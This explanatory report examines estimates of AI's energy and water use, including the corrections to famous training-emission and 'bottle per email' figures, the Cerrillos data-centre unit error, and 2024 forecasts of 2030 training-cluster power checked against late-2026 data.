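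Most of the gap arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate in the search was trained at full size. The search had tested candidates on a small "proxy" task and scaled up only the best designs, so this assumption made their estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor is about 4.7, which Google rounds to five. The difference in PUE explains a factor of 1.4, and Google's more efficient chips presumably explain the other factor of about 3.3. Cleaner electricity did not contribute, because both calculations used about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

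The proxy assumption was a mistake, although Patterson and colleagues accept that it was an easy one to make from the original paper. The factor of 4.7, by contrast, arises because Strubell and colleagues estimated a search on ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, while Patterson and colleagues estimated the search that Google ran. A laboratory without Google's equipment would have used several times more energy than Google did.

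Journalists then made the error worse by reporting the search's emissions as those of training one model. Researchers run such a search once and can reuse the resulting design many times. Patterson and colleagues estimated that using the Evolved Transformer in a Google chatbot called Meena saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Ordinary training runs soon emitted more than the mistaken figure anyway. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly as much as ten cars over their lifetimes. The 49 GWh for training a model like GPT-4o is 38 times the GPT-3 estimate. Strubell and colleagues were also right that developing a model can use far more computing than a single training run. Their language-processing project took 4,789 training jobs and about 2,000 times the computing hours of training the model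 once.

### Reasoning models and agents

The estimates of around 0.3 Wh are for short replies from ordinary chat models. Energy use rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens a model generates, and reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output from 300 to 5,000 tokens, the energy per reply rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. A long reasoning reply in 2025 therefore used more energy than de Vries estimated for an ordinary reply in 2023.

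Luo, Li and colleagues measured the same pattern in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026). They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. With reasoning on, the model generated 75% more tokens on hard competition mathematics problems and 21% more on an easier set, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

An agent uses even more energy because it calls a model repeatedly, running commands and reading files between calls, and each call includes the history of the task so far. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent contains 68,000 tokens of context, while a typical chat prompt contains 750–1,050.

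Such long requests would use a lot of energy if the server processed all of the text each time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an input of 100,000 tokens could use almost 40 Wh. But the server can keep its earlier results in memory, which is called caching. In the median Copilot request, about 63,000 of the 68,000 tokens come from the cache, leaving about 5,000 to process.

The most complete measurement for a whole agent task comes from Luo and colleagues. They gave their model 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, and measured the power of the entire server. Completing one task took 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh, which is about 35 minutes of work at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. The GPUs accounted for 56% of the power, close to their share when the same server answered chat requests, so measuring only the GPUs would have missed 44%.

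A commercial service would use much less than 830 Wh for the same task with the same model. Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, so the server used 63 times as much energy per generated token as when it answered many short chat requests together. Dividing 830 by 63 gives 13 Wh, which is probably too low because agents have much more context to process. A commercial service should therefore use between 13 and 830 Wh for the task, excluding cooling, or as much as roughly 40 to 2,800 short chatbot replies at 0.3 Wh each.

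The largest commercial models probably use more energy per token than Qwen3.8-27B. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.09 Wh per reply for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.39 Wh for one with 405 billion. Google has published a measurement for Gemini prompts, but no company has published one like it for agents, so the energy used by a typical commercial agent task is still uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

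Adding more agents usually uses more energy too. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared energy use across software engineering tasks, and a model without an agent used the least in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware. Set-ups with several agents never used the least, though they did best at detecting security vulnerabilities.

### From one reply to the total

Energy per reply is useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. The increase from heavy use of agents is less clear. Ten agent tasks a day at 13–830 Wh each would use 0.13–8.3 kWh, or 0.4–29% of the household's daily 29 kWh.

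Whether AI scaling can continue depends on total energy use, which can't be estimated well from a typical reply. A billion replies at the 0.31 Wh median would use 0.31 GWh, but Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.73 GWh a day for a billion queries. Their figure is higher because long replies pull the average above the median, and because a service needs spare machines and enough capacity for its busiest hours. They estimate that the total would rise to 1.7 GWh if a tenth of the queries were long reasoning queries, and that more efficient models, software and chips could bring it back to 0.8 GWh.

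Even then, chat is a small part of AI's electricity use. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, which at 0.73 Wh each would use about 0.7 TWh a year. The 30 GW of AI chips sold through 2025 would use about 190 TWh a year at 71% of capacity. Short ChatGPT replies would be less than 1% of that, so nearly all of it must go to other uses, such as training, experiments, longer requests and other companies' services. This is why Mytton objects to forecasts that multiply the energy of a query by the growth in users.

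Total energy use can rise even as energy per reply falls. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Even if each person's use had stayed the same, that twentyfold rise would outweigh a tenfold cut in energy per reply.

De Vries's estimate of the energy per reply was about ten times too high for the chatbots of 2025, but the forecast of total demand in the same commentary was too low. The forecast, based on server sales, was that Nvidia might ship 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, which would draw 9.75–15.3 GW at full power. If the power of all AI chips roughly doubled in 2025, about 15 GW of the 30 GW sold by the end of that year was new. In that case, sales in 2025 reached the top of de Vries's range two years early, or the middle of it if the 30 GW includes cooling.

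Even if each reply had used 2.9 Wh, electricity costs would not have stopped growth. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.9 Wh costs 0.024 cents. That is about 7% of Patel and Ahmad's estimate of 0.36 cents for the computing, similar to the share in the one-gigawatt example.

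## Water: the bottle per email and the Cerrillos data centre

Most estimates of AI's water use multiply electricity by litres per kilowatt-hour, so any error in the electricity figure carries over to the water figure. This is how one researcher's estimate for GPT-4 led to the claim that AI uses a bottle of water to write an email. Another widely read claim, that a Google data centre in Chile could use a thousand times as much water as the people living around it, came from a document that confused litres with cubic metres.

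### Where the water goes

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common design in which air or liquid carries heat from the racks to a loop of chilled water, and a third loop takes it to an outdoor cooling tower. There, warm water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.7 kWh, so a tower that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators also drain some of the water and replace it.

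Many sites use much less water because they can cool with outside air when the weather is cool. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five giant American operators consumed an average of 0.55 litres on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2024, with companies ranging from 0.10 to 1.36.

Power stations use water too, mostly to cool their steam. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that American power stations withdraw an average of 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour and consume 3.1 litres. They return the other 93% or so, usually to the same river or lake. Data centres evaporate about three quarters of the water they withdraw, most of which is drinking water from a public supply. Other customers of those supplies consume about 12% of the water they take.

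Hydropower complicates the average because water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams. Analysts can count all of that evaporation or only the increase since the dam was built, and they can assign it all to electricity or divide it among electricity, irrigation and flood control. Masanet shows that the American figure for hydropower ranges from 4.3 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour depending on these choices. These and other differences in method produce a 24-fold spread in estimates for American data centres. Koomey, a co-author of the Berkeley Lab studies, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks data centres' footprints should exclude power stations' water, since people rarely count it for other industries.

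Chip factories also use large amounts of very pure water, but most estimates omit it because there is so little data. Li and colleagues think the amount is probably significant. They cite Apple, which attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain.

### The bottle of water

Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues first estimated the water behind a chatbot reply for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had written that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, so Li and colleagues assumed 0.004 kWh for a reply of 150–300 words. At American averages, with a PUE of 1.17, the calculation is:

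0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) litres per kWh = 0.017 litres

At 17 millilitres (ml) a reply, a 500 ml bottle is enough for about 30 replies. Only 2.2 ml of the 17 evaporates at the data centre. A bottle would be enough for about 70 replies in Ireland but only ten or eleven in Washington State, where much of the electricity comes from dams. Li and colleagues summarised this as a bottle for every 10 to 50 replies.

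In September 2024 the Washington Post published a new calculation by Ren, in which GPT-4 used 519 ml of water to write one 100-word email. Fortune and many other outlets repeated the figure. The water use per kilowatt-hour had hardly changed, but the assumed energy had risen from 4 to 140 Wh. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 draws about 10 kilowatts, so 140 Wh would run the whole machine for about 50 seconds, although such servers handle many requests at once.

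Ren did not publish a derivation. In *I might have found the specific way*, Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI and the environment, reconstructs one from Ren's remarks on a podcast. He thinks Ren probably started from about 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email written by Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many. Multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives about 133 Wh.

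If that is what Ren did, the estimate has two large errors. GPT-4 reportedly activated only about 280 billion parameters for each token, so scaling by the total made the result about six times too high. The Llama measurement came from a research set-up, and Microsoft researchers later wrote that such set-ups can overstate commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times. Masley identifies two smaller errors of about 1.5 times each and concludes that the figure was roughly 50 to 250 times too high. This range is rough because the errors Masley multiplied may overlap, but it implies 0.5–2.6 Wh per email, which is much closer to other estimates.

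Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that Ren no longer stands by the figure, and Ren distanced himself from the Post's report in an interview for Deseret News' *Fear of data centers outpaces knowledge about them* (2026). In May 2026 Ren estimated that the average chatbot reply uses about 15 ml of water including power stations, about 5 ml of it in the data centre. This still looks high for a short reply. At the rates in the 2023 calculation, 15 ml corresponds to 3.5 Wh, while recent estimates of about 0.3 Wh per reply give 1.3 ml, or almost 400 replies to a bottle.

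Companies' figures differ mostly because they count different things. Google's median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 ml of water, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes, but that covers only water used on site. Adding the water used by power stations, at the American average, would bring it to about 1 ml. Elsworth and colleagues write that the French company Mistral reported 45 ml for a 400-token reply from its chatbot. That figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which includes indirect water use. It is still 45 times Google's figure with power stations included, so the rest of the gap must come from a less efficient model or service, or from other items in the assessment.

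A long agent task, however, could plausibly use a bottle of water. At the same rates, 500 ml corresponds to about 120 Wh, and the range of 13–830 Wh for one software task corresponds to 55 ml to 3.5 litres.

### The Cerrillos data centre

Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago, where Google proposed a data centre in 2019. In the book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population. Google's environmental filing listed 169 litres of drinking water per second, or 5.33 billion litres over a year. Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, which the municipal water service had given as Cerrillos's residential use in 2019, and got 1,045.

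Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that Hao's figure of 5.1 million litres a year would leave each resident less than a glass of water a day. A local government document gave 54.1 million cubic metres a year for the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people. That is around 230 litres per person a day. Masley concluded that Hao's figure must have been in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

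Hao replied that the number came from a freedom of information request. She had found it strange before publication and had asked the water service to check the units, but got no answer. Other journalists and organisations in Chile then told her that the number was right. After Masley's challenge, Hao and a Chilean colleague confirmed the error, and Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December 2025. With residential use at 5.10 billion litres, the ratio is 1.045. In the book's corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

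Masley's own ratio is 0.22. He argued that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, not what it expected to use. Google's data centres at The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same amount and used about 20% of it. Masley therefore assumed about a million US gallons (3.8 million litres) a day, which he put at 3% of the water system's sales. That share of its 650,000 customers is 19,500, and 19,500 divided by 88,000 is 0.22. But a million gallons a day is 1.38 billion litres a year, not the 1.77 billion he used, so the result should have been 0.19.

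| Data centre's yearly use | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5.33 billion litres: 169 litres a second all year | Cerrillos homes, 5.10 billion litres (Hao) | 1.05 |
| 1.77 billion litres: assumed normal use | Cerrillos's share of all water sold, 7.3 billion litres (Masley, before rounding) | 0.24 |
| 1.38 billion litres: a million gallons a day | Cerrillos homes, 5.10 billion litres | 0.27 |
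| 1.04 billion litres: actual use at The Dalles | Cerrillos homes, 5.10 billion litres | 0.20 |

Residential use is the better denominator for a comparison with residents, because Masley's total includes water for shops and factories, but the numerator matters more. Hao kept the maximum because researchers do not agree on a discount and because operators can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought 48% more for its data centres in Aragon, Spain. But hardly any cooling system draws its maximum all year. In the part of The Dalles where a Google data centre uses most of the water, demand on the busiest day is 2.2 times the average. Applying that factor to Cerrillos would give a ratio of 0.47 if Google's 169 litres a second was a realistic peak with no safety margin, and nearer 0.2 if it included a large margin.

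Even the lowest ratio is high for one building in a country with a long drought. WIRED reports that Google paused the project and then halted it after a court ordered the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

### The projection for 2027

Hao's second correction concerned a projection by Li and colleagues that global AI demand would account for 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. Hao had originally written that AI "could consume" this much fresh water, right after a passage about drinking water. Hao now writes that AI "could use" the water, most but not all of it fresh, and compares the amount with half of what the United Kingdom withdraws.

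Li and colleagues started from de Vries's forecast that AI would use 85–134 TWh in 2027, and added 10% for cooling and losses. Power stations would withdraw 4.10–6.46 billion cubic metres of water to generate this electricity, at 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. Data centres would withdraw another 0.1–0.16 billion for cooling, 2–3% of the total.

Consumption would be much lower, at 0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9% of the withdrawal. Power stations account for 0.29–0.46 billion of this and data centres for 0.09–0.14 billion. Treating the whole projection as drinking water that evaporates in data centres would therefore overstate their consumption almost fiftyfold. Masley's estimate that 3% of the headline number was drinking water is also slightly wrong, because he used a forecast of on-site use at all American data centres in 2028. On the same basis as the headline number, data centres'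 own consumption is 2%, and not all of that is drinkable.

Withdrawal still matters in some places. A power station needs enough water in its river to operate, even if it returns nearly all the water it takes, and the returned water is warmer. But people downstream can use that water again, so total withdrawals do not measure how much water a region has lost.

The water projection was too low because de Vries's forecast was too low. At the same rates of water use, the 190 TWh a year that AI chips sold through 2025 could use would consume roughly 0.8 billion cubic metres of water. Hao's original figure was about eleven times too high as an estimate of 2027 consumption, but growth in AI has already narrowed that gap.

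### Dry places, hot days and missing data

National totals make data centres look like a minor user of water. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 they will account for 0.6–1.1% of withdrawals from American public water systems if they use as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. Their share of consumption would be 4–7%, because so much of the water they withdraw evaporates.

The strongest evidence of a problem is local. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) notes that the West and Southwest hold about 20% of American servers but account for about 70% of the industry's water footprint when each litre is weighted by local scarcity. Masley's counterexample is Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Data centres there were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12% of the county's water, while golf courses use 29 billion. Han and colleagues object to such comparisons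 because drinking water makes up only about 10% or less of what golf courses use. If the share in Maricopa is 10%, golf courses there still use about three times as much drinking water as data centres.

Comparisons with golf courses do not address their main concern, which is demand on the hottest days. A water utility must size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the busiest day of the year. Demand on that day is 1.5 to 2.5 times the average for most customers combined, but Han and colleagues estimate 3 to 10 times for data centres. The ratio is highest at sites that cool with air for most of the year and use evaporation only in hot weather, so a design that saves water over the year can still need a large supply capacity. One AI data centre in Wisconsin will use about 23,000 gallons on an average day but has requested 700,000 gallons a day of capacity.

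Han and colleagues calculate that 100 megawatts of IT equipment cooled by evaporation typically needs 0.5–2.5 million gallons a day of water capacity. In the latest national survey, from 2006, American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. A gigawatt site would need 5–25 million, more than most towns have in reserve. Nationally, new data centres would need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of extra capacity by 2030 if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, or 227–604 million if it falls by 10% a year. New York City's average supply, about 1,000 million gallons a day, falls within the higher range. These national totals add up local peaks that will fall on different days, so they measure how much capacity utilities must build, not how much water they will deliver.

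Newton County, Georgia, could not supply a data centre that asked for about six million gallons of water a day in 2025. Its water rates may rise by 33% over two years to pay for new capacity, compared with a usual 2% a year. In Iowa, West Des Moines Water Works said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they could greatly reduce their peak water use. Masley writes that he has found no place in America where a data centre's normal operation has caused problems with access to water. This can be true despite these cases, because a utility can prevent a shortage by refusing a request or making customers pay for new pipes.

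Poor disclosure makes these disputes hard to settle. Fewer than a third of operators measure how much water they use per unit of computing energy. In 2022 The Oregonian had to fight a city in court to learn how much water a Google data centre used, because the city called the number a trade secret. In Uruguay the environment ministry released Google's planned use, two million gallons of drinking water a day, only after a researcher sued. That figure was probably also an upper limit, and Masley estimates actual use would have been about 0.3% of the local system's supply. Most companies that publish anything give yearly totals, but towns need to know peak use. Caltech makes the same criticism of many state disclosure bills.

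### Delays, redesigns and dry cooling

Water has delayed and changed projects more often than it has stopped them. After protests during a drought, Google redesigned its data centre in Uruguay to cool without water and cut it to a third of its original size. In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta has an agreement for eight million gallons a day, but the full supply will not arrive until 2031, so the site may not reach full capacity before then. Google's planned data centre in Botetourt County, Virginia, can start with two million gallons a day, but expanding to eight million will require the water authority to develop new sources decades earlier than planned.

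Money is rarely the obstacle to supplying a data centre with water. Han and colleagues estimate that each million gallons of daily capacity costs $10–40 million. At that rate, supplying a gigawatt site would cost between $50 million and $1 billion, at most about 3% of the $38–47 billion needed to build the site. The slow part is finding the water and getting permission to use it, which can take 20 years or more for a new source.

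Operators who can't get enough water can use dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes like a car radiator. Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that water capacity could be a "binding constraint", but that data centres without it usually turn to dry cooling. Water therefore limits a site's choice of cooling system, and limits computing only indirectly, because dry cooling uses more electricity and can worsen a power shortage.

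Dry cooling adds modestly to a data centre's electricity use over a year. Of two Nevada data centres run by the same company, the one that relied mainly on dry cooling had a PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the one that relied on evaporation. At the one-gigawatt site described earlier, that would add 0.45–0.72 TWh a year, costing $38–60 million, less than 1% of the yearly cost of owning and running the site. The Nevada figures suggest that dry cooling usually doesn't increase total water use, though Li and colleagues warn that it can, because power stations need water to supply the extra electricity. That electricity would consume about 0.2–0.35 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing, compared with the roughly one litre that Google's data centres consume on site.

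The extra power needed on the hottest days is a bigger problem. Han and colleagues report that evaporative cooling cuts peak power demand by 10–35% compared with dry cooling. A site that peaks at 1.2 GW with evaporative cooling would therefore need another 130–650 MW with dry cooling, at the same time as households are running their air conditioners. The upper end comes from companies that want water allocations, so the lower end is a safer guide for new designs.

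A data centre with "closed-loop" cooling may still consume water, because the term often describes only the sealed liquid that cools the chips. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes 0.5–1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. The loop needs little more after that, but the heat must still leave the building, and the outdoor equipment may evaporate water to remove it. Meta describes its Lebanon site as closed-loop, yet it has reserved the eight million gallons a day for the hottest weather. A site that uses no water can still depend on power stations that do. The data centre behind the research in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) evaporated none, but generating the electricity for the work consumed 15.9 million litres.

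Hotter-running AI chips may ease the trade-off. Masanet estimates that if the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler works without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C, which is rare in most climates. This would let many new sites avoid both evaporation and most of the extra energy that dry cooling usually needs. It would help less in the hottest places, and liquid-cooled AI racks still release about a fifth of their heat into the air, which has to stay cooler than the liquid.

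The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics projected in December 2025 that within five years water would matter more than access to power in choosing where to build data centres. That could happen in dry regions or small towns while computing keeps growing elsewhere. Water would hold back the industry as a whole only if dry cooling also became impractical, which depends mainly on whether operators can get enough electricity on summer afternoons.

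## Two 2024 forecasts of training clusters for 2030

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster, a group of chips working together on one model, to draw about 100 GW in 2030. Two months later Epoch AI, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw about 6 GW. Both extrapolated past growth to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. Their power estimates differ 17-fold because they converted operations into chips and watts differently.

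### Epoch's route to 6 gigawatts

The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and by mid-2024 it had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by 4⁶, or 4,096, to about 2 × 10²⁹.

To estimate the power needed, Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 needs up to 1,700 watts including its server and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger and would need about 136 GW if nothing else changed.

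Epoch divided 136 GW by 24, the combined effect of three changes it expected by 2030. Chips were improving by about 28% a year in operations per watt, which gives a factor of four. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast for the same power. Training runs were getting about 20% longer each year, which gives a factor of three. The result was 5.7 GW, which Epoch rounded to 6.

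Longer runs save no energy because they spread the same work over more days. The only energy saving is the factor of eight from using less energy per operation. A run three times as long as Llama's would last 216 days and use up to 29 TWh at 5.7 GW, or 4.5% of what Berkeley Lab expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

### Which limit Epoch expected first

Epoch then estimated how large a run each input would allow in 2030.

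| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch based its estimate for a training run spread across several sites on growth forecasts by utilities and analysts. It put the capacity of American data centres at about 40 GW in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. It assumed that uses other than AI would grow by 8% a year, from 37 to 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times AI's capacity in late 2023. If the company with the most capacity had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run could draw 8 GW.

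Epoch expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited by how fast suppliers could expand advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's middle estimate was that one developer could have 100 million for training.

Data and latency looked less pressing. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. Developers usually enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times more text allows about 900 times more computing, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸ operations in total. Images and video might triple the supply of data. Models could also write training text, but generating it might take as much computing as the training. Latency is a limit because a model must finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and a larger model takes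 longer over each batch. Larger batches help only up to a point, which limits the size of a run that has to end within nine months. Epoch placed that limit at least 15 times above the 2030 run.

Epoch concluded that the trend could continue to 2030, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the second. But it thought power would be easier to expand, because many companies build power plants and few make advanced chips. The extra power would also be affordable. An H100 cost about $30,000, and paying for its share of a new gas plant and the fuel would add up to $6,000, or 20%. By 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each operation would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power as in 2024 and the extra cost would rise to 40%. The calculation assumes that builders could get turbines, transformers and grid connections at roughly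 2024 prices, and Epoch warned that they might not.

### Aschenbrenner's ladder

Aschenbrenner multiplied the size of the largest cluster by ten every two years, in line with an estimate that training compute was growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. The projection started from GPT-4's 2022 cluster of about 25,000 A100s, equal to roughly 10,000 H100s. Aschenbrenner assumed a constant one kilowatt per H100-equivalent through 2030, which allowed for some improvement on the 1,400 watts an H100 needed at the time with its supporting equipment.

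| Year | Forecast cluster | Forecast power | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | GPT-4's cluster drew about 22 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100-equivalents, 139 MW of IT power |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million, 946 MW of IT power |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Largest planned sites: 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion) and 2.3 GW (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin) |
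| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | No site of this size under construction |

The 2030 cluster was forecast to cost more than $1 trillion. At $25,000 per H100, with chips making up half the cost of a cluster, a cluster of 100 million H100s would cost $5 trillion. If computing per dollar improved by 35% a year for six years, the cost would fall to about $0.8 trillion.

A cluster drawing 100 GW all year would use over a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. Aschenbrenner said power was probably the largest constraint on supply, but a solvable one. Shale wells around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW, and about 1,200 more wells would supply the cluster. He saw the real obstacles as climate commitments and slow permits.

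Without its 24-fold reduction in power, Epoch's calculation would have reached 136 GW, not far from Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in whether they expect training to need less power for the same amount of computation. Scaling up Llama's set-up 5,000 times would take 80 million H100s, close to Aschenbrenner's 100 million. Eight-bit arithmetic and longer runs reduce that to 13 million, although Epoch's own count is almost 20 million. More efficient chips then reduce the power needed for each H100's worth of computing.

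### The score at the end of 2026

The 2026 figure held up well. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, xAI's second site near Memphis, at 946 MW of IT power in September 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, the Amazon campus for Anthropic, first at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 remained the largest in computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast 1.4 million for 2026.

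Aschenbrenner was forecasting clusters, but these are whole sites. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and xAI all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that a developer need not use a whole data centre as one training cluster, even if all the servers there are networked together.

Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent was also right for 2026. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,531 MW of IT power and 1.82 million H100-equivalents when complete. That is 840 watts per H100-equivalent, or 1.0–1.2 kilowatts with cooling and losses. But chips keep improving, and Meta's Hyperion, due in early 2028, should need only about 450 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If efficiency continues to rise by 40% a year, the figure will be about 230 watts in early 2030, and a cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents will need about 23 GW of IT power instead of 100 GW.

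The cost forecast holds only if the target is computing power rather than electrical power. Colossus 2 costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. If computing power per dollar improves by 35% a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.3 trillion in 2030. But at Colossus 2's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW of sites would cost $3.8 trillion. In a 2025 article on a national AI project, Epoch AI likewise found that a site of the size Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

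Epoch's forecast is harder to check because companies have stopped publishing the size of their training runs. Its trend implied a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, and xAI's Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The trend reaches 1.3 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. No public record shows a run that large, but the hardware for one exists. At 40% of peak speed, which Llama's cluster achieved, Colossus 2 could finish such a run in about 17 days.

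The largest sites currently have much more power than the largest training run would need under Epoch's forecast. Growth from 27 MW in 2024 to 5.7 GW in 2030 is about 2.4-fold a year, which would put the largest run at roughly 220 MW in late 2026. New Carlisle has more than five times that, including cooling. Companies build such large sites partly because they also need them for experiments and for serving users.

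### World AI power

Total AI capacity has grown much faster than Epoch expected. In 2024 Epoch projected that AI in the United States alone would need about 30 GW in 2030. By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips already needed about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

The 2024 projection covered capacity at American data centres, while the 2025 estimate covers chips sold worldwide, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI based its allowance for servers, networks and cooling on Nvidia's GB200 racks, so the total is less certain for other chips. It also extrapolated some of the last quarter's sales.

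A joint study by Epoch and EPRI assumes that the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, which gives it about 15 GW at the end of 2025. In another Epoch AI dataset, the United States has three quarters of the computing power of AI supercomputers, which would give it about 22 GW. If capacity in watts keeps growing about 1.9-fold a year, American AI chips will need 30 GW between mid-2026 and early 2027, at least three years earlier than Epoch projected, even allowing a few months for installation.

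Epoch had called its projection arguably conservative because it used utilities' forecasts of actual growth rather than the most they could supply. AI companies then outgrew those forecasts. The assumption that one company would hold a third of the total was too generous, at least for the leading developers. Epoch based that share on Google's stock of chips in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. The two errors roughly cancel, since a developer with a tenth of 100 GW worldwide, using 80% of it for one run, would have the same 8 GW.

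The world total now seems likely to pass 100 GW well before 2030. If chips sold in 2025 needed 15 GW, and sales in watts grew 1.8-fold in 2026, buyers added about 27 GW that year, bringing the stock to 57 GW. Even if sales then stayed flat, the stock would pass 100 GW in 2028. The joint study had called more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030 plausible. Its estimate of existing American capacity, 5 GW in August 2025, was probably too low when published, because half of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2024 already needed about 7.5 GW.

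Aschenbrenner's separate forecast for the whole industry has held up better than his forecasts of the largest clusters for later years. He expected the chips sold in 2026 to use 5% of American electricity generation, or about 24 GW of continuous power, close to the 27 GW estimated here. He expected total investment to grow more slowly than the largest clusters, roughly doubling each year.

### The 2025 range

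The joint study, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), updated the power forecast for a single training run. It started from Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 H100s at a site that could draw about 150 MW. The study forecast 1–2 GW per run by 2028, and Epoch AI summarised the result for 2030 as 4–16 GW.

The calculation follows the same steps as the 2024 one. Training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. Hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, and runs get 10–20% longer each year, a smaller increase than before because companies don't want to wait most of a year while their rivals' methods improve. Dividing 4.2 by these factors gives power growth of 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The low end of the published range instead uses the 2.2-fold annual growth observed since 2018. Starting from 150 MW in August 2025, power reaches 4.8 GW at the start of 2030 if it grows 2.2-fold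 a year, and 16 GW if it grows 2.9-fold.

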